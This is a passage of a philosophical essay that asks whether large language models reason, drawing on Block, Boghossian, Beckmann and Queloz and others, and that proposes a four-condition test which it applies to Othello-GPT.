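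The sceptics' argument works only if anything that reasons would solve the problem. This is false of the four-card Wason task, which most people fail. The enthusiasts' argument works only if nothing could solve the problem without reasoning, and people have been wrong about that before. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. An investigator found that it was reacting to tiny movements by people who knew the answer. Melanie Mitchell's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) uses a horse that performed mathematics as a warning. In the 1990s, a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess by brute-force search, which had been hard to imagine.

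Both arguments have weaker versions that are about probability. How far a result should change someone's mind depends on the ratio

(chance of the result if the system reasons) / (chance of the result if it does not)

A result is almost no evidence either way if it is about equally likely whether or not the system reasons. Suppose that 10% of reasoners solve the Wason task and that nothing else can solve it. A failure then has a 90% chance if the system reasons and a 100% chance if it doesn't, so a failure is very weak evidence against reasoning, though a success would show that the system reasons. A careful person and a pocket calculator both multiply two three-digit numbers correctly nearly every time, so a correct product is almost no evidence of reasoning. The most useful problems are those where reasoning would lead to a different answer than other processes would, such as whether to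 walk or drive to a car wash.

Estimating the second probability requires knowing what a system could do without reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a system that doesn't reason could, in principle, hold any conversation a person could.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that contains a list of every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers who write the list imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

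When a user types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The user types C, and the machine looks for conversations that start with A, B and C. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always has a sensible reply.

Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could still be intelligent. The argument excludes only some ways of producing the right words, most clearly looking them all up.

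Block argues that a machine could have intelligence of its own, even though people programmed it, if they gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

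*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a good enough test of behavior might be all we need. Asking about this morning's news wouldn't be a good enough test because, as Block points out, an intelligent person stranded on an island couldn't answer either.

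No real language model could work like Block's machine. If the user had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation with 20 turns could go 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ ways, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. A network with a trillion weights can't store that many replies, so it has to compute most of them. Block's machine shows that the right behavior doesn't strictly prove intelligence, but it isn't a serious theory of how ChatGPT works. The serious theories differ on what kind of computation the network does.

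### Statistics, retrieval or simulation

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2026) argues that disputes over whether models match patterns or have humanlike abilities stem from deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. This would explain why people who accept much the same experimental results describe the models so differently.

Højer claims that language models perform statistical inference, not reasoning, because a model can be described as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The present state is the text that the model can currently read. Neither the training nor the design of the network forces the text that follows to obey logic, so Højer sees only generalization from a sample of text.

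This description is too broad, because a program that applied the rules of logic perfectly to texts of limited length would also be a Markov chain, one that gave every valid conclusion a probability of 100%. The same problem arises in Block's argument, since a lookup table and a calculation can produce exactly the same outputs. We therefore can't tell from the inputs and outputs alone what happens in between.

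Højer asks whether the complicated processing inside a network should change how we describe what it does, and answers that the network is still only producing the likeliest next token. But a network's training goal doesn't determine the method it learns. The small network that grokked modular addition was trained only to predict answers, and it learned to calculate them using rotations. Højer is right that models aren't guaranteed to be logically consistent, but neither are people.

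Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a claim about how models reach their answers. He told Quanta Magazine that, given how models learn, guessing a solution is much easier for them than describing how to reach it step by step. He therefore doubts that the written steps record any reasoning. He compares them to words people mumble to jog their memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter. This would explain why models trained on search records from the wrong maze could still solve mazes.

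It is less clear what "retrieval" excludes. To solve a new problem by retrieval, a model has to find several fragments and join them in an order that works. When researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Kambhampati could call this two retrievals, the second of which depends on the result of the first. But many people use "simple reasoning" to mean reaching a conclusion that depends in the right way on an intermediate result. His view would be easier to test if he specified which combinations of retrieved fragments a model should be unable to make.

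Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take the opposite view. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say it can be "purely behavioral". Models have learned to imitate people thinking aloud, and can build on or correct what they have written. People also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and often use shortcuts without understanding why they work. Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning is brittle because the models lack common sense and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

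Simulating something sometimes produces the real thing, as when a simulated addition gives a real sum. However, Block's machine is a problem for Kempt and Lavie, because its programmers could fill its list of replies with perfect examples of thinking aloud. Kempt and Lavie could answer that the machine doesn't solve problems through its *own* intellectual capacity. That seems right, but it implies that whether a system reasons depends on something besides its behavior.

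Names that imply mental abilities make this dispute harder to settle. Mitchell repeats Drew McDermott's warning against "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a program loop "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised renaming the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it carries out part of understanding. We can likewise call a "chain of thought" "intermediate text". The claim that a model "corrects itself" then becomes the claim that, after a mistake, some of its intermediate text makes a right answer more likely. An experiment can test this, and Zhao and colleagues found that models ignored some of their own written checks.

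### Understanding at several levels

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for three kinds of understanding inside a model, arranged in tiers, rather than trying to give one answer for the whole model.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The middle tier is understanding the state of the world, in which a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many separate facts with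 a rule that generates them. The main example of this tier is the modular addition network.

They hold that these mechanisms work alongside memorized text and crude heuristics in a "motley mix", and that the better mechanism doesn't always determine the output. In one model, researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could outweigh its effect. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that all apples are fruits.

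Some of these mechanisms can be separated. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text from memory but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

This account fits the uneven test results well, but it is about understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz distinguish from abstract reasoning. Recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge in a photograph, for example, doesn't involve drawing a conclusion. The highest tier also raises a problem, because a pocket calculator embodies the principles of addition, yet few people would say it understands them. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its rule during training, whereas engineers built the rule into the calculator. That difference is real, but it concerns where the ability came from, not what happens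 when someone asks for a sum.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply more directly to the charge that models only memorize answers and apply shallow shortcuts. They cite the modular addition network and Othello-GPT, which learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello and did equally well when a game's opening move never appeared in its training data. Memorized answers can't explain either result. But both networks are small, and each learned a single task. The results show that a network can learn a general method by predicting tokens, which some sceptics had denied, but they don't show that ChatGPT uses one when it answers a particular question.

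Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether models have beliefs and desires. They think the strongest reason for doubt may be that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently.

*Language and Thought* (2025) sets a deliberately low standard for reasoning: a system must regularly make reasonably good inferences about many subjects, without relying on pure memorization or something close to it. According to the paper, once we see that models aren't simply parroting their training data, the conclusion that they perform inference "needs little argument". But it needs more argument than that, because a model can also answer by using heuristics, which are neither parroting nor inference. For example, a chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed may not be repeating an answer from its training data, but it hasn't worked out that the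 car has to be there.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the binary view a better basis than any of these authors does. Boghossian (2014) proposed that people infer something only if they take their premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, illustrates the condition with a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he doesn't infer from his having fun that there is suffering. Someone who thinks "It rained last night, so the streets are wet" does draw a conclusion, because they treat the rain as a reason to believe that the streets are wet.

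Boghossian recognizes several grades of human inference and numbers them like versions of a program.

| Grade | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | The thinker asks what follows, sees that the conclusion does, and knows which principle makes it follow |
| 1.75 | The same, but the thinker doesn't know the principle |
| 1.5 | The conclusion comes quickly and automatically, as with the wet streets |
| 1.25 | A child does the same, and may be unable to think about what supports what |

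In Boghossian's example of the lowest grade of reasoning, Jack is playing hide and seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He reasons that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another one. Boghossian holds that Jack tacitly takes his premise to support his conclusion, much as people follow the rules for operating a phone without thinking about them until something goes wrong.

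The four grades differ in how explicit the thinking is, but Boghossian counts them all as inference in the full sense, which he denies to machines. Such inference gives the thinker a good or bad reason for a belief, and we can hold the thinker responsible for how well they reason. We hold a machine's designers or users responsible for its reasoning, not the machine itself. On this view, even solving every problem would not be enough for a model to count as reasoning.

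This binary view doesn't support the argument that a model fails at something and therefore doesn't reason. People often take premises to support a conclusion that they don't support, which *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) calls "bad taking". If bad taking is still taking, as Boghossian's remarks about bad reasons suggest, then a reasoner can get almost any problem wrong.

Boghossian's condition also excludes animals. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith calls this reasoning, but Boghossian disagrees because it is hard to see the bird as having the control over its thoughts that responsibility requires. Other philosophers reject the condition itself. According to *How LLMs Might Think*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum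 hold that explicit taking occurs only in an especially rich kind of inference, and that ordinary inference requires less.

If taking can be tacit, so that Jack can satisfy the condition without being able to describe what he is doing, we also need some way to tell whether a model satisfies it. We can look at what happens when a step is wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models sometimes wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when they were given it on its own. In those cases, whatever the models could detect about the step's validity evidently didn't control what they wrote. That counts against taking at those steps, but it leaves open what happens at the valid ones.

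Boghossian is interested in whether people are rational in managing their beliefs, and he doesn't claim that his meaning of "inference" is the only correct one. "It's up to us to say what we're interested in", he writes. Someone with a different interest could reasonably define the word differently.

### How "reasons" can work like "bald"

Even if reasoning comes in degrees, the question "Does it reason?" can often have a plain answer. Baldness is also a matter of degree. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet a man with no hair is bald and a man with 100,000 hairs isn't. Similarly, we can say that a good mathematician reasons and a toaster doesn't, though there may be cases in between where neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right.

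A yes-or-no word can therefore describe something that comes in degrees and still be useful.

Baldness also depends on both how much hair there is and where it is. Two people could count every hair on a man's head and still disagree about whether he is bald. Similarly, two researchers could agree on how a model performs on new problems, long problems and reworded problems, but disagree about whether it reasons because they weight these results differently.

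Whether partial success justifies saying that a model reasons usually depends on why we are asking. A mathematician who has software to check proofs might be happy with a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, because a failed attempt wastes only time. A hospital that let a model check prescriptions unsupervised might want fewer than one error in a thousand. A psychologist who hopes to learn about human thought from a model would care about how it reaches its answers, and a higher success rate wouldn't make up for the wrong kind of process.

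Some researchers would rather avoid the word "reasoning." Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Discussing abilities is enough for many practical purposes, but a model's score on old problems isn't enough to predict how it will do on new ones. Its performance on new problems depends partly on whether it has a method or a collection of shortcuts.

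Once someone has chosen a purpose and a cut-off, whether a model meets the cut-off is a question of fact. They should choose both before they see the results, just as they should decide beforehand what counts as a slip.

### A test for basic reasoning

The word "reasons" can be used to distinguish a system that works things out from one that recalls answers or reacts to surface cues. Used this way, it doesn't require the system to be conscious, responsible or as reliable as a person. The arguments above suggest four conditions for applying it.

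| Condition | What it excludes | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| The system succeeds on new cases | Stored answers | Goldstein and Levinstein |
| Reaching the answer takes several linked steps | Recognition and single lookups | Quanta Magazine's definition of reasoning |
| Irrelevant changes make little difference | Shortcuts based on wording or familiar content | Højer |
| Changing a step changes the answer to match | Steps that are only for show | Beckmann and Queloz |

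The intermediate steps can be written or internal. Block's machine fails the first condition because its programmers wrote down every case in advance. It also fails the fourth, because it has no intermediate steps to change. The fourth condition also captures part of Boghossian's idea that a reasoner draws a conclusion *because of* the premises, but it leaves out responsibility, which no experiment on a network could detect.

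Othello-GPT is a good test case because researchers have examined both its moves and its internal activity. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color, sometimes in several directions at once, so knowing which move placed a disc isn't enough to tell its current color.

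The model was trained only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or shown a board.

The Othello model meets the first condition. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model was equally successful in those games.

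On the second condition, there is evidence of at least two linked steps. To find a legal move, a player must work out which discs are where and then which moves that position allows. Probes could read the state of the squares from the model's activations with error rates as low as 1.7%. But the model could work out the current position from the whole list of moves at once, rather than going through the game move by move as a person would.

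The withheld games also partly test the third condition. Othello's starting position is symmetrical, so each game with one opening has an equivalent with any other opening, in which only the names of the squares differ. The model's equal success means that the change of names made little difference on average, but an average can hide individual failures. A stricter test would check whether the model predicts the same legal moves for pairs of games that reach the same position by different moves.

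The evidence is best for the fourth condition. Researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc from black to white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the record to choose its moves.

Beckmann and Queloz also report that the model contains many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighboring squares are occupied. The test allows many narrow rules in place of a single elegant algorithm, as long as the rules together produce a position that the next step uses.

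By this standard, Othello-GPT reasons in a basic way about which moves are legal, although the third condition needs more evidence. It can't reason about anything else, and it wouldn't satisfy Boghossian. It could also meet the standard at move 20 but not at move 58. In the last few moves, it seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler shortcuts are good enough when few squares are empty.
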